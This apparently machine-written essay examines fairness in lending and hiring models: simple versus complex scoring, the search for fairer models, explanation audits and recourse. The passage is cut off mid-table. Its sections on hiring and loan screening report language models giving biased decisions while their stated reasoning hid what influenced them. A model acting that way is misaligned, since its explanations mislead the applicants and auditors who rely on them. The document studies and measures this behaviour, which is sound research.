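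### Which models the theorems cover

A linear score is a weighted sum of features, like the points in the six-line table. Kleinberg and Mullainathan exclude linear scores from their definition of simplicity and leave them as an open question. A weighted sum can take as many different values as *f* does, and the average *f* among people with the same total may differ from that total.

Their results still apply to many scoring tables. They extended the improvement theorem to any group-blind rule that pools people who differ and scores each pool by its true average. A lender's scoring table is such a rule if the lender ranks each points total by the actual repayment rate of the applicants who get it. The 250 trees may be one too, if they give the same score to people whose chances of repaying differ. The theorem therefore doesn't justify choosing the trees over the table, because it guarantees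 only that some better rule exists, which may be neither of them.

The disadvantage condition also requires more than a lower average in Group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which the average *f* is 0.182 in Group A and 0.174 in Group D, mainly because more people in Group A have the most important feature. But Group D has the higher average among people with that feature (0.825, against 0.72 in Group A) and a slightly higher average among people without it. A decision-maker who looks only at this feature would make more efficient decisions by also considering group membership, and this would benefit Group D. A lender cannot assume that the theorems apply just because one group repays less often on average.

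### Measuring the loss

The theorems don't show how much fairness a lender gives up by using a simple model. To measure that, researchers need to know which other models the lender could have used. They study the Rashomon set, which contains the models of a given kind whose error is within a small, chosen margin of the lowest possible. These models can make very different decisions. If the best model is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants, another can be wrong about a different 10 per cent. The two are equally accurate but disagree about 20 per cent of applicants, and if those disagreements fall unevenly across groups, one model will be fairer than the other.

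Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, found the range of fairness gaps in this set without listing all its members. They worked with scoring tables whose points, or coefficients, come from a short list of whole numbers. An optimisation program first finds the table with the fewest errors on the training records. It then searches for the tables with the lowest and highest fairness gaps between two groups, while keeping errors and the number of non-zero coefficients below set limits. Gaps in one direction count as positive and gaps in the other as negative. The program proves that no table within those limits has a gap outside this range, which trial and error cannot do.

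One of their datasets covers about 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, and the task is to predict who will default. The results below show how much more often, in percentage points, the tables flagged women than men as likely defaulters. A negative number means they flagged men more often.

| Accuracy margin | Up to 15 coefficients | Up to 9 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5.9 to 16.0 | No such table |
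| 5% | −7.7 to 18.5 | 1.7 to 9.8 |
| 10% | −12.0 to 21.5 | 0.9 to 12.4 |
| 20% | −13.7 to 23.6 | −5.3 to 17.6 |

The margins are smaller than they look. A margin of 1 per cent means 1 per cent of the difference in accuracy between the best table and a rule that predicts the more common outcome for everyone. If the best table were right 84 per cent of the time and the rule 78 per cent, a table within the margin could be at most 0.06 percentage points less accurate than the best one. On the 500 training records that Langlade and colleagues used, this is less than one extra error.

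With 15 coefficients, a designer could choose between almost equally accurate tables, including one that flags women 16 points more often than men and another that flags men 6 points more often than women. With nine coefficients, no table met the strictest margin. At margins of 5 and 10 per cent, even the table most favourable to women flagged them slightly more often than men on average. Langlade and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, a lender who insists on nine coefficients and a margin of 10 per cent or less cannot avoid discriminating against women.

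That conclusion is too strong. The figures are averages over five random samples of 500 customers, and the results for the table most favourable to women had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The results could not vary that much if women had been flagged more often in every sample, so in at least one sample some nine-coefficient table must have flagged men more often. The proof also covers only the training records, and a table's fairness gap may differ for new applicants.

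The limit on size also excluded the most unfair tables. At a margin of 5 per cent, it reduced the largest gap against women from 18.5 points to 9.8. The limit therefore reduces the risk of a large gap when a lender never checks for fairness, but a lender who searches for the fairest table can find a fairer one if larger tables are allowed.

The loss of fairness from using a small model varied across datasets and fairness measures. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, tables with five coefficients and a margin of 20 per cent flagged African-American defendants at a rate at least 18.7 points higher than other defendants. On US census data, used to predict who earns a high income, tables with fewer than 20 coefficients always favoured men when measured by statistical parity, but some of the smaller tables favoured women when measured by equal opportunity. Ferry and colleagues review an experiment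 in which changing the number of features in a model also had no consistent effect on fairness. The effect depended on how strongly the protected attribute, the other features and the outcome were correlated.

The effect of limiting a model's size also depends on the kind of model. Langlade and colleagues repeated the credit analysis with decision diagrams, which are flowcharts whose branches can rejoin. At the 1 per cent margin, diagrams with up to seven tests had gaps from −19.3 to 27.9 points. With a limit of four tests, the range was almost the same, from −18.1 to 27.2. But each test weighs many features at once, so even a diagram with four tests is not easy to read, and counting tests is a poor way to measure its interpretability.

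*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compared interpretable models with black boxes on reoffending data from Florida and Kentucky. Several of the interpretable models were as accurate and fair as the black boxes, and some of them fit in a simple table.

### Searching for the fairer model

A lender who chooses a model for accuracy alone will probably miss the fairest one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) compares deliberate search with random choice among models of nearly equal accuracy. It treats a model as a list of decisions, one for each person. If a lender thinks an applicant has a 55 per cent chance of repaying, refusing instead of approving reduces the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.1. If the chance is 95 per cent, the reduction is 0.9. The lender can therefore remove a gap in approval rates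 with the least loss of accuracy by reversing the most uncertain decisions first.

The lender in the opening example, with 100 applicants from each group, could close its 24-point parity gap by changing 24 decisions, in some mix of approvals to refusals in Group A and refusals to approvals in Group D. If every ten changes led to one fewer correct decision on average, the lender would make 2.4 fewer correct decisions out of 200, lowering its accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

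On real data, the loss of accuracy was often smaller. Dai and colleagues could remove the entire gap while losing less than half a point of accuracy on a German credit dataset and a health dataset, and just over two points on census data. Models drawn at random from the same set were much less fair. Repeated random draws helped in some cases. On the German data, choosing the fairest of 40 models within two points of the best accuracy would cut the gap by 46 per cent. On the health data, random draws from the full set did little to reduce the gap.

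A lender who wants a readable rule cannot count on savings this large, because Dai and colleagues searched every possible list of decisions, including lists that no ordinary training method would produce. Like the rule that moved the ten strongest Group D applicants to the front, their method also uses group membership to choose which decisions to reverse, so two applicants with the same estimated chance of repaying can get different answers. Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how far a firm may use protected attributes to reduce a disparity.

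To close the gap in the German data, the method reversed the decisions of 11.6 per cent of women, compared with 3.3 per cent of men. Dai and colleagues treat this as a disparity in who receives arbitrary decisions. But the method only makes reversals that narrow the gap, so every reversal in the group with fewer approvals turns a refusal into an approval, which many of those people would welcome.

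Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, are less optimistic about what a search can achieve. They simulated a hospital choosing which patients to enrol in a care programme with too few places for everyone. A patient qualified by having enough chronic illnesses in the coming year. They used four methods to generate many models with nearly equal performance, and had each model select the patients it rated most likely to qualify. Then they compared these selections with every possible selection that included as many qualified patients.

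The measure of unfairness was the average number of illnesses among selected Black patients divided by the average among selected White patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The fairest selection found by any of the four methods had a ratio of about 1.2, but an equally successful selection with a ratio of about 0.9 was possible. Depending on the method, 10 to 30 per cent of qualified patients were never selected by any model.

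Jain and colleagues offer several reasons for this shortfall. They could only sample from the Rashomon set, and every sampled model gave the places to the highest-scoring patients, with no element of chance. Bias in the data may also lead every accurate model to underrate the same qualified people. The ideal selection also relies on knowing which patients turned out to be qualified, which no hospital can know when it chooses. The ratio of 0.9 is better understood as a limit than as an option the hospital overlooked.

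The two studies are compatible because Dai and colleagues tried directly to reduce the gap, whereas Jain and colleagues generated models without regard to fairness and then picked the fairest. In the hospital study, one of the four methods produced short scoring tables and the other three produced neural networks. The fairest tables were about as fair as the fairest networks, and the tables predicted about as well, which offers some reassurance to designers of simple models.

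Firms also need to know when they may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. Under US disparate impact law, a firm can defend a disparity as a business necessity, but may still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would have served it equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should therefore look for such alternatives before they deploy a model. It requires an alternative to be as accurate as the firm's model, but concedes there are good reasons to doubt this test, which assumes that accuracy is a stable and reliable measure.

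Critics object that the search for a fairer model might never end, because one more attempt could always find one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) provides statistical tools for estimating the value of further searching, and a procedure for a firm to show that it has searched enough. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer and Raghavan (2024) argue that no purely numerical definition is adequate. A model can look fairer on the records a firm used to find it but be no fairer on new ones, so formal definitions are unreliable when there is no separate data for testing. They conclude that the law must rely on a standard of reasonableness.

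### Fairness corrections that people cannot read

Some ways of making a model fairer also make it harder to interpret. Ferry and colleagues cite *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* for the observation that fairness methods often rely on transformations that people cannot interpret. One type of method changes the data before training. For example, a lender might adjust the recorded incomes of both groups until the two distributions match. The line "income of £35,000 or more" would then refer to adjusted income, not the income on an applicant's payslip, so applicants could read the table but not work out their own scores.

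Another type of fairness method corrects the decisions after the model has produced them. If the lender approves some applicants just below the cutoff by lottery, the published table no longer determines who gets a loan. A separate cutoff for each group would be much easier to explain, but it explicitly uses group membership, which the law may forbid.

A lender can avoid both problems by building the fairness requirement into the training. Langlade and colleagues do this by searching for the table with the smallest gap, and the result is still an ordinary table of points. Ferry and colleagues note that finding the best small model under a fairness constraint often takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale, although researchers have found ways to speed up the search for some kinds of rule. The search is much easier for a table with six lines and a few thousand records than for a large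 model, so computation is least likely to stop the designers who most want a readable result.

### When readable models are fairer

A readable table can expose discrimination that would be hard to spot in 250 trees. Langlade and colleagues print one of their tables for the Taiwanese credit data:

| Feature of the customer | Points |
|---|---|
| Late with the most recent payment | 5 |
| Late with the payment before that | 5 |
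| Late with a payment several months earlier | 2 |
| University education | 2 |
| High repayment several months earlier | 2 |
| Female | 2 |

The table predicts default for anyone with more than 10 points. A man who was late with the two most recent payments and has no other points scores 10 and passes. A woman with the same record scores 12, so the table predicts that she will default. Anyone who reads the last line can see this without collecting any data. The penalty for women was probably avoidable. At the same accuracy margin, Langlade and colleagues could on average find tables with nine coefficients that flagged men about 5 percentage points more often than women.

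But the table alone doesn't show how large the disparity is, because that also depends on how many men and women have each feature. This table flagged women 4.6 percentage points more often than men.

Interpretable features can also prevent a model from learning human prejudice. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as the truth, then created biased scores by adding up to 2.5 points on average for men and subtracting the same for women. They trained models to predict the biased scores.

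Some of the admission models used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. These models had no field for the applicant's gender, but a simple model could infer it from the embeddings almost perfectly. The admission models therefore learned the bias. At the highest level of bias, a policy of admitting the top 20 per cent would have admitted practically no women, and the quality of the class, measured by the original scores, would also have fallen. Even when the embeddings were made from texts without names, pronouns and similar clues, a model could still predict gender fairly well.

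For comparison, Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff on a rubric of 396 measures that the staff considered relevant, covering areas such as coursework, grades and work experience. A language model scored each application on every measure, and a separate model learned to weight the scores. When the researchers altered the indications of gender in an application, the rubric model's prediction barely changed. At every level of bias, the class it selected was also the most gender-balanced and had the highest original scores.

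The rubric model did better with less information, which seems to contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan. The results differ because the models learn from different kinds of data. In the theorems, each cell's score is an average of true values, so removing detail can only hide people's merits. When past decisions are biased, extra detail can also help a model reproduce the bias. In the admissions study, models that used both the embeddings and the rubric predicted the biased scores better than the model that used the rubric alone, but predicted the original scores worse. A lender that trains a model on its loan officers' past decisions is closer to the admissions study, while one whose records show who repaid is closer to the theorems, at least for the loans it made.

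The rubric is also far from simple as the theorems define it. It has many more features than the lender's 87, but people can interpret it because each measure means something to admissions staff. Designers who want interpretability without discarding useful facts could likewise choose features for their meaning instead of keeping only a few. This takes considerable work. Isley and colleagues had to study the programme's guidelines, observe its evaluations and take part in its committee's discussions.

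A model that uses meaningful features can still learn bias if past evaluators rewarded the wrong ones. Isley and colleagues simulated evaluators who favoured applicants with degrees in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model treated male and female versions of the same application alike, and it admitted a more balanced class than the model using embeddings. But the rubric recorded applicants' degree subjects, so the model learned to favour the same degrees, and the quality of the class declined as the favouritism grew.

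## Can explanations hide unfairness, and can fairness be hard to explain?

Anyone who reads the Taiwanese credit table can see that it adds two points for being female, but a lender whose model is made of 250 trees has no such line to show. An auditor might therefore ask the lender to explain its decisions and check the explanations for signs of discrimination. The auditor can still miss discrimination this way, even when the lender is honest. A lender that corrects an unfair model may also struggle to explain the correction to the people it affects.

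### Two models, one explanation

Suppose an auditor tests two models on 500 loan applications. One model approves people who earn £35,000 or more, and the other approves people who live north of the river. In these applications, everyone who earns that much lives north of the river and everyone else lives south of it.

| Applicant | Applications tested | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|
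| £35,000 or more, north | 300 | Approve | Approve |
| Under £35,000, south | 200 | Refuse | Refuse |
| £35,000 or more, south | 0 | Approve | Refuse |
| Under £35,000, north | 0 | Refuse | Approve |

The models make the same decision in all 500 cases. An explanation method that uses only these applications and decisions has the same information about both models, so it must give both the same explanation. Yet if most members of Group D live in the south, the postcode model will refuse most of them whatever they earn.

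The auditor could tell the models apart with one made-up application from a high earner in the south. Many explanation methods use made-up applications, changing features and recording how the output changes, but they can't try every combination. Even if each of the lender's 87 features were a yes/no question, there would be more than 10²⁶ possible applicants, and two models could agree on all the ones tried and differ on the rest.

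Popoola and Sheppard generalise this problem. They define explanations as fair if people who share all the features relevant to the task get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. They claim that for any post-hoc method that can only submit inputs to a model and read its outputs, there are two models that the method explains identically, even though one meets this condition and the other violates it. They conclude that no improvement to these methods could enable them to certify procedural fairness.

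Taken literally, the claim is flawed. Under the definition, whether a model passes depends on its explanations, so two models with the same explanation for every applicant would both pass or both fail. The claim makes sense if the unfair model mistreats applicants whom the audit did not cover. The proof relies on this, since it requires the two models to agree only on the inputs that the method tries.

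The claim therefore doesn't hold when an auditor can test every possible input. The lender's six-line table has six yes/no features, so there are only 64 possible applicants. An auditor could try them all, and any other model that agreed with the table on all 64 would treat every applicant as the table does. An auditor who can see the scores and knows that each is a sum of points needs only seven applicants to work out every line: one with none of the six features, and six with one feature each.

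Complete testing still doesn't show what caused the differences between applicants' files. An auditor can detect any direct use of group membership by changing the group recorded in a file and running the model again. The postcode model passes this test because it ignores the group field. Whether it is unfair depends on what the rest of the file would have looked like if the applicant had belonged to the other group. If Group D live in the south because landlords in the north turned them away, the right comparison changes the postcode along with the group, and the decision may change too. If the groups prefer different areas, the auditor might leave the postcode alone. The auditor can't tell from the model's outputs which comparison is right, because the outputs contain no information about why people live where they do.

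Popoola and Sheppard accept that causal assumptions can fill this gap. Their claim fails for an auditor who knows how group membership affects the other features and can run the model on every file needed to apply that knowledge. An auditor without that knowledge can match similar people from the two groups and compare their explanations, but must assume that the matched people do not differ in any unrecorded way.

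An audit of explanations can still find faults. Popoola and Sheppard say that it gives a lower bound on fairness, but "a lower bound on unfairness" would be more accurate, because a model may be more unfair than the audit shows.

An accurate explanation can still hide unfairness. For a lending model that uses postcodes, a feature attribution would correctly list the postcode but would not show that it stands in for group membership. Explanations can also make a fair model look unfair. Ferry and colleagues report that explanations of a fair model's decisions can wrongly rely on sensitive features, so an auditor might accuse a lender that has done nothing wrong. They also describe a limit on measuring whether an explanation is fair. Researchers treat the explanation as a small model and test it on made-up people similar to the applicant. Nobody knows whether made-up people would repay, so this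 test can check statistical parity but not equal opportunity. Cresswell, like Ferry and colleagues, notes that explanations can be made to look fair when the model is not.

### Neutral reasons for biased hiring

Language models that screen job applicants have passed simple fairness tests and then failed more realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real information technology resumes and varied the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. They asked models whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models from Google and Mistral. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

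With little other context, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates, and the gap for Mistral's model rose from 2 points to 11. An auditor who had tried only the simple prompts would have passed all four models. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and they persisted when the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

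The models' stated reasoning would not have revealed the bias. When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared in the Meta setting, but it came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. In the settings with significant gaps, neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 resumes for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name suggested a different group, and none of its reasoning mentioned the name's influence. Earlier tests had shown that stated reasoning often omits factors that influenced the answer, and here the omission concealed a difference in treatment that employers care about and may be liable for.

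A rejected candidate could not have spotted the problem, because each reason given can be true. If the stated reason is a lack of management experience, the candidate may well lack it. The decision is unfair because the same shortcoming did not count against an identical candidate with a different name, which nobody can see from one explanation.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the open models internally. They averaged each model's activations over texts that signalled one group, did the same for the other group, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction in which the model represents race or gender. During screening, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

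The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had derived the edit from a separate set of synthetic texts. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college. But an employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot access its activations, and so cannot make the edit.

### Tests on other models

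Later work found smaller gaps in the same direction. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used resumes from Karvonen and Marks's study to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all of which reasoned before deciding. A language model proposed attributes that might affect decisions, and the researchers compared versions of each resume with and without each attribute. They flagged an attribute as a hidden bias if it shifted decisions significantly but the models mentioned it in their reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. Most of the hidden biases in hiring shifted decisions by 3 to 5 points, and they favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black people.

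They also tested 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others with the same finances, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where it changed the decision. In one pair of applications, the same debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points, a bias most auditors would not think to look for.

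Grok mentioned demographics much more often. For one race-related attribute, it did so in 67.5 per cent of its responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant to the loan, which doesn't prove that the background had no effect. Comparing decisions on matched applications is a better test than reading the stated reasons, although it can only find biases that a person or model has proposed.

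The broadest test of recent models had less worrying results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for names associated with Black or White people. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. But the models answered only yes or no, so the study doesn't show whether their reasons would have disclosed a bias. The prompts also didn't describe the company's culture, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested had looked fair in simple settings too.

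A model told to be fair still needs to be tested for bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting even when prompted to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

### Does asking for reasons make decisions fairer?

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decide more fairly when they have to justify their decisions. The study used 18 models and 4,100 resumes written for jobs in Singapore. The researchers started with 100 neutral resumes without names and made 40 versions of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a man or woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. In one setting, a model compared each version with the neutral resume. In the other, it scored every resume separately, and the researchers counted how often each group got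 the top score for a job.

They measured disparity as the difference between the most and least successful groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for a rationale of two or three sentences had this effect on the average:

| Setting | Disparity without a rationale | Disparity with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the neutral resume | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Separate scores | 0.063 | 0.072 |

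The increases are small. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant. The results give an employer no grounds for relying on asking for reasons as a remedy, though they don't show that it does harm. Karvonen and Marks's results support the same conclusion, since reasoning removed the gap in one setting but not in another.

The bias was different in Singapore. Chinese and Caucasian men did best, and Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. Some of the candidates' details, such as membership of a robotics club, may have been relevant to the job. But none of the jobs required a particular language, and when candidates differed only in the languages they spoke, the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models that Tan and colleagues tested. An auditor who knew only the American results would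 have looked for a bias in favour of minorities.

### Explaining two cut-offs

Suppose the lender discovers that its model approves too few of the people in Group D who would repay. It keeps the model but sets a cut-off of 620 for Group A and 600 for Group D, assuming the law allows this. An applicant from Group A scores 610, and the lender refuses the loan. It would have approved the same applicant in Group D, so group membership was one of the reasons for the refusal. The lender could give any of these reasons, all of them true:

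| Reason in the letter | What the applicant does not learn |
|---|---|
| Your credit use was too high | The score they needed, and that it depended on their group |
| You scored 610 and needed 620 | That 600 would have been enough in Group D |
| You scored 610, and the cut-off is 620 for Group A and 600 for Group D | Why there are two cut-offs |

Standard explanation tools lead to the first letter because a feature attribution explains the score, and the lender uses group membership only after the model has produced that score. Cresswell warns that such corrections can disconnect the model's internal decision-making from the predictions people use.

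The difficulty affects only applicants who score from 600 to 619. Anyone with a higher or lower score would have received the same decision in either group, so the lender can explain that decision without mentioning groups.

The third letter gives a complete account of what happened, but the lender still has to justify the decision. If people in Group D with 600 points repay as often as people in Group A with 620, the lender can reply that it holds everyone to the same level of risk, and that the score understates how reliably Group D repay. If people with equal scores repay equally often in both groups, that reply would be false. In that case, the lender is accepting more risk from Group D in order to close a gap, and the refused applicant is a safer borrower than some of the people it approved. The lender may have good reasons for this, but they concern the two groups rather than anything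 the applicant did or could change.

The exact numbers may be even harder to defend if an algorithm chose them. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes a method that picks a cut-off for each group so that approval rates match. To limit the loss of accuracy, the method keeps both cut-offs as close as possible to an estimated probability of 50 per cent. This gives a precise reason for a cut-off of 620, but few applicants would find it satisfying.

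An audit of explanations could even favour the less informative letter. If two applicants, one from each group, have identical files and 610 points, an attribution of their scores is the same for both, so it is fair by Popoola and Sheppard's definition. An honest account of the two decisions would fail that definition because it would have to mention the different cut-offs.

A lender could try to avoid discussing group membership by training a model that never sees it but must approve both groups at similar rates. If the groups differ in the features that predict repayment, the model has to favour other features that are more common in Group D. For example, it might award points for a short credit history. A letter could then list every reason for a decision without mentioning groups. But the points would help Group A applicants with short histories and disadvantage Group D applicants with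 long ones, and the lender could not justify them by saying that a short history makes people more likely to repay.

### When chance decides

Some measures of fairness, such as equalised odds, are harder to satisfy with cut-offs. Equalised odds requires groups to have equal approval rates among the people who would repay, as equal opportunity does, and also among those who would default. One cut-off per group often can't achieve both, so a common correction gives each group two cut-offs and chooses between them at random. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes another version, which calculates a probability of reversing the model's decision for each combination of group and decision, then selects at random whose decisions to change.

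Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, show how the method with two cut-offs would treat applicants in US credit data. White applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both have a 50 per cent chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants have a 97.2 per cent chance. The method never gives white applicants that chance, and it never gives black applicants a 50 per cent chance.

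If the lender refuses the applicant who scored 49.5, nothing in the file explains why someone who scored 25 got a loan. The full explanation is that the applicant lost a draw whose odds were set by their group. A counterfactual explanation doesn't help much either, because raising a score from 30 to 45 leaves the odds at 50 per cent. If the lender makes a new draw for each application, the best advice might be to apply again.

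Small and colleagues replace the fixed odds with a smooth curve for each group, so that between the cut-offs a higher score always gives a better chance of approval. In their tests, the curves preserved accuracy and fairness between groups, and treated people with similar scores more alike. They also give applicants a reason to improve their scores. The lender would still have to explain that the curve depends on the applicant's group and that the decision was partly random.

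### Explaining corrected data

A lender can also correct the data before training, most simply by including more records from Group D. Cresswell notes that an explanation method may then overemphasise the features associated with that group. The explanation could accurately describe the model and still mislead anyone who uses it to learn what makes people repay.

Other methods transform every applicant's data to remove information about their group. A neural network turns the original features into a new list of numbers, and researchers train it so that nobody can work out an applicant's group from the list. The lender's scoring model uses only these numbers. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the numbers have no meaning on their own. An attribution might show that the fourth number counted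 heavily against an applicant, but neither the applicant nor the lender would know what that meant.

Cerrato and colleagues address this problem by making the network produce a correction for each original feature. The lender adds the corrections to the applicant's data, so the corrected features still represent income and debt. The researchers adapted four existing methods in this way and found negligible losses in fairness and performance. They designed the approach for tables with a moderate number of features and exclude text and images from its scope.

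Readable corrections raise the same problem as the two cut-offs. An applicant who learns that the network subtracted £1,500 from their income can follow the calculation, but will probably ask why the lender made the change. By contrast, few rejected candidates could follow Karvonen and Marks's edit, which shifts a model's activations along a direction, but an employer can justify it in one sentence, because its purpose is to stop race and gender from affecting the decision.

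## Does every group get equally good explanations?

A lender could approve two groups at the same rate and still give one of them worse explanations. Refused applicants in that group would then find it harder to understand the decision, contest it or work out what to change. Their explanations may be less accurate or point to changes that are harder to make. In some systems, people can also follow more of the decisions made about one group than about the other.

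### Explanations that fit one group better

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested post-hoc methods that imitate a black box with a simpler model. They measured faithfulness by agreement, the share of people for whom the simple model and the black box make the same prediction. One method, LIME, fits a small linear model around each person. When LIME explained a neural network's predictions of who earns a high income, agreement differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. On data about who passes the US bar exam, agreement for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. Average agreement was above 85 per cent in all these tests, so anyone who checked only the average would have missed these gaps.

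The gap between men and women fell to 2.4 points when the black box was a logistic regression, which is much closer to the linear models that LIME fits. SHAP had no gaps when it could use every feature, because its attributions always add up to the model's output, but gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to some of the features. A lender that shortens its explanations to make them readable may therefore make them less faithful for one group than for another. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the minority.

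Unequal errors can also mislead an auditor. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the parity gap measured from an explanation differs from the model's actual gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, counting a wrongly predicted approval as +1 and a wrongly predicted refusal as −1. Suppose the lender's model approves 54 of 100 applicants in Group A and 30 of 100 in Group D, and a simple rule imitates it. The rule matches the model for everyone in Group A, but in Group D it approves ten people the model refused and refuses two the model approved. It therefore approves 38 people in Group D, so the parity gap appears to be 16 points instead of 24. If the rule had wrongly refused ten people instead of two, the gap would have been correct, but 20 people in Group D would have had an explanation that contradicted the model's decision about them.

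Making a model's decisions fairer doesn't reliably make its explanations equally good for every group. On the bar exam data, Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the neural network to reduce its parity gap from 14 points to 9. For a small decision tree that imitated the network, the gap in agreement with the network fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap in AUC, which here measures how well the tree separates the people the network passes from those it fails, rose from 5.8 points to 7.0.

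Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, found disparities less often. They compared how faithful and how long each group's explanations were, and whether the explanations stayed the same when the researchers altered a file slightly or ran the method again. Of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure, 30 showed a significant disparity, and chance alone could have produced about eight. On the faithfulness measure that worked for both kinds of model, most of the disparities arose with neural networks. Dai and colleagues don't think unequal length is itself a fault, because a model may really use more features for one group, and forcing the explanations to be equally short could make them less faithful.

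Later work on language models found disparities much more often. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on five small models, including BERT and GPT-2. Explanations for male and female texts differed significantly in 72 per cent of 5,040 tests, and the disparities persisted when the researchers trained models from scratch on perfectly balanced data. However, disparities were most common when the task was to identify the gender in a sentence, which is very unlike a lending decision.

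### Letters written by language models

A lender may calculate the reasons for a refusal without a language model, then use one to put them into words. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens tested this arrangement on 400 people with unfavourable predictions about credit, employment or education. They gave five language models each person's details and the three most important SHAP attributions, and asked for an explanation.

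The weaker models often replaced a surprising reason with a more plausible one. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. This much experience was more common among women (53 per cent) than men (26 per cent). As a result, the letters correctly described the effect of the most important feature for 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men. Young employees also got less accurate letters, but relabelling them as older made almost no difference, so the model did not seem to be reacting to group membership.

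Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 made few such mistakes and showed no significant gaps in faithfulness. But in its letters to rejected law school applicants, Claude assured 38 per cent of non-white applicants, and only 12 per cent of white ones, that race or gender had played no role. These disclaimers took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15 per cent of the features outside the top three, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers withheld race from the model. When they withheld all protected attributes, Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant disparity between groups with either model, though with only 100 people per dataset they could have missed small ones.

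Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, compares how five models justified the same decision for people with different names or other demographic details. The paper reports significant disparities in all eight properties studied, including length and tone. The main tests are weak evidence of unfairness because they use the absolute difference between two explanations, which is above zero whenever the wording affects the measure, even if no group does worse overall.

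### How hard it is to get approved

Recourse is a change that would get a refused applicant approved, and its difficulty is the effort that the easiest such change takes. Suppose two applicants each score 50 under the lender's six-line table and need 60. One has a clean payment record and low credit use but has made three credit applications in the past six months, and only has to wait until the oldest drops out of the count. The other is the refused applicant from the opening example, who must get a £5,000 raise, stay in the job for about two more years, or pay off more than £2,000 on a £10,000 credit limit. The second applicant has a much harder task, despite having the same score.

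The same advice can also take more effort for some people than for others, as *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out. Paying off £2,000 takes five months for someone who can spare £400 a month, and 20 months for someone who can spare £100.

Recourse can be unequal even when the decisions are perfectly accurate and satisfy both statistical parity and equal opportunity. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) gives an example in which two groups differ only in how widely their incomes are spread. In this version with invented figures, half of each group earn more than the cutoff and would repay, and the other half earn less and would default:

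| | Group A | Group D |
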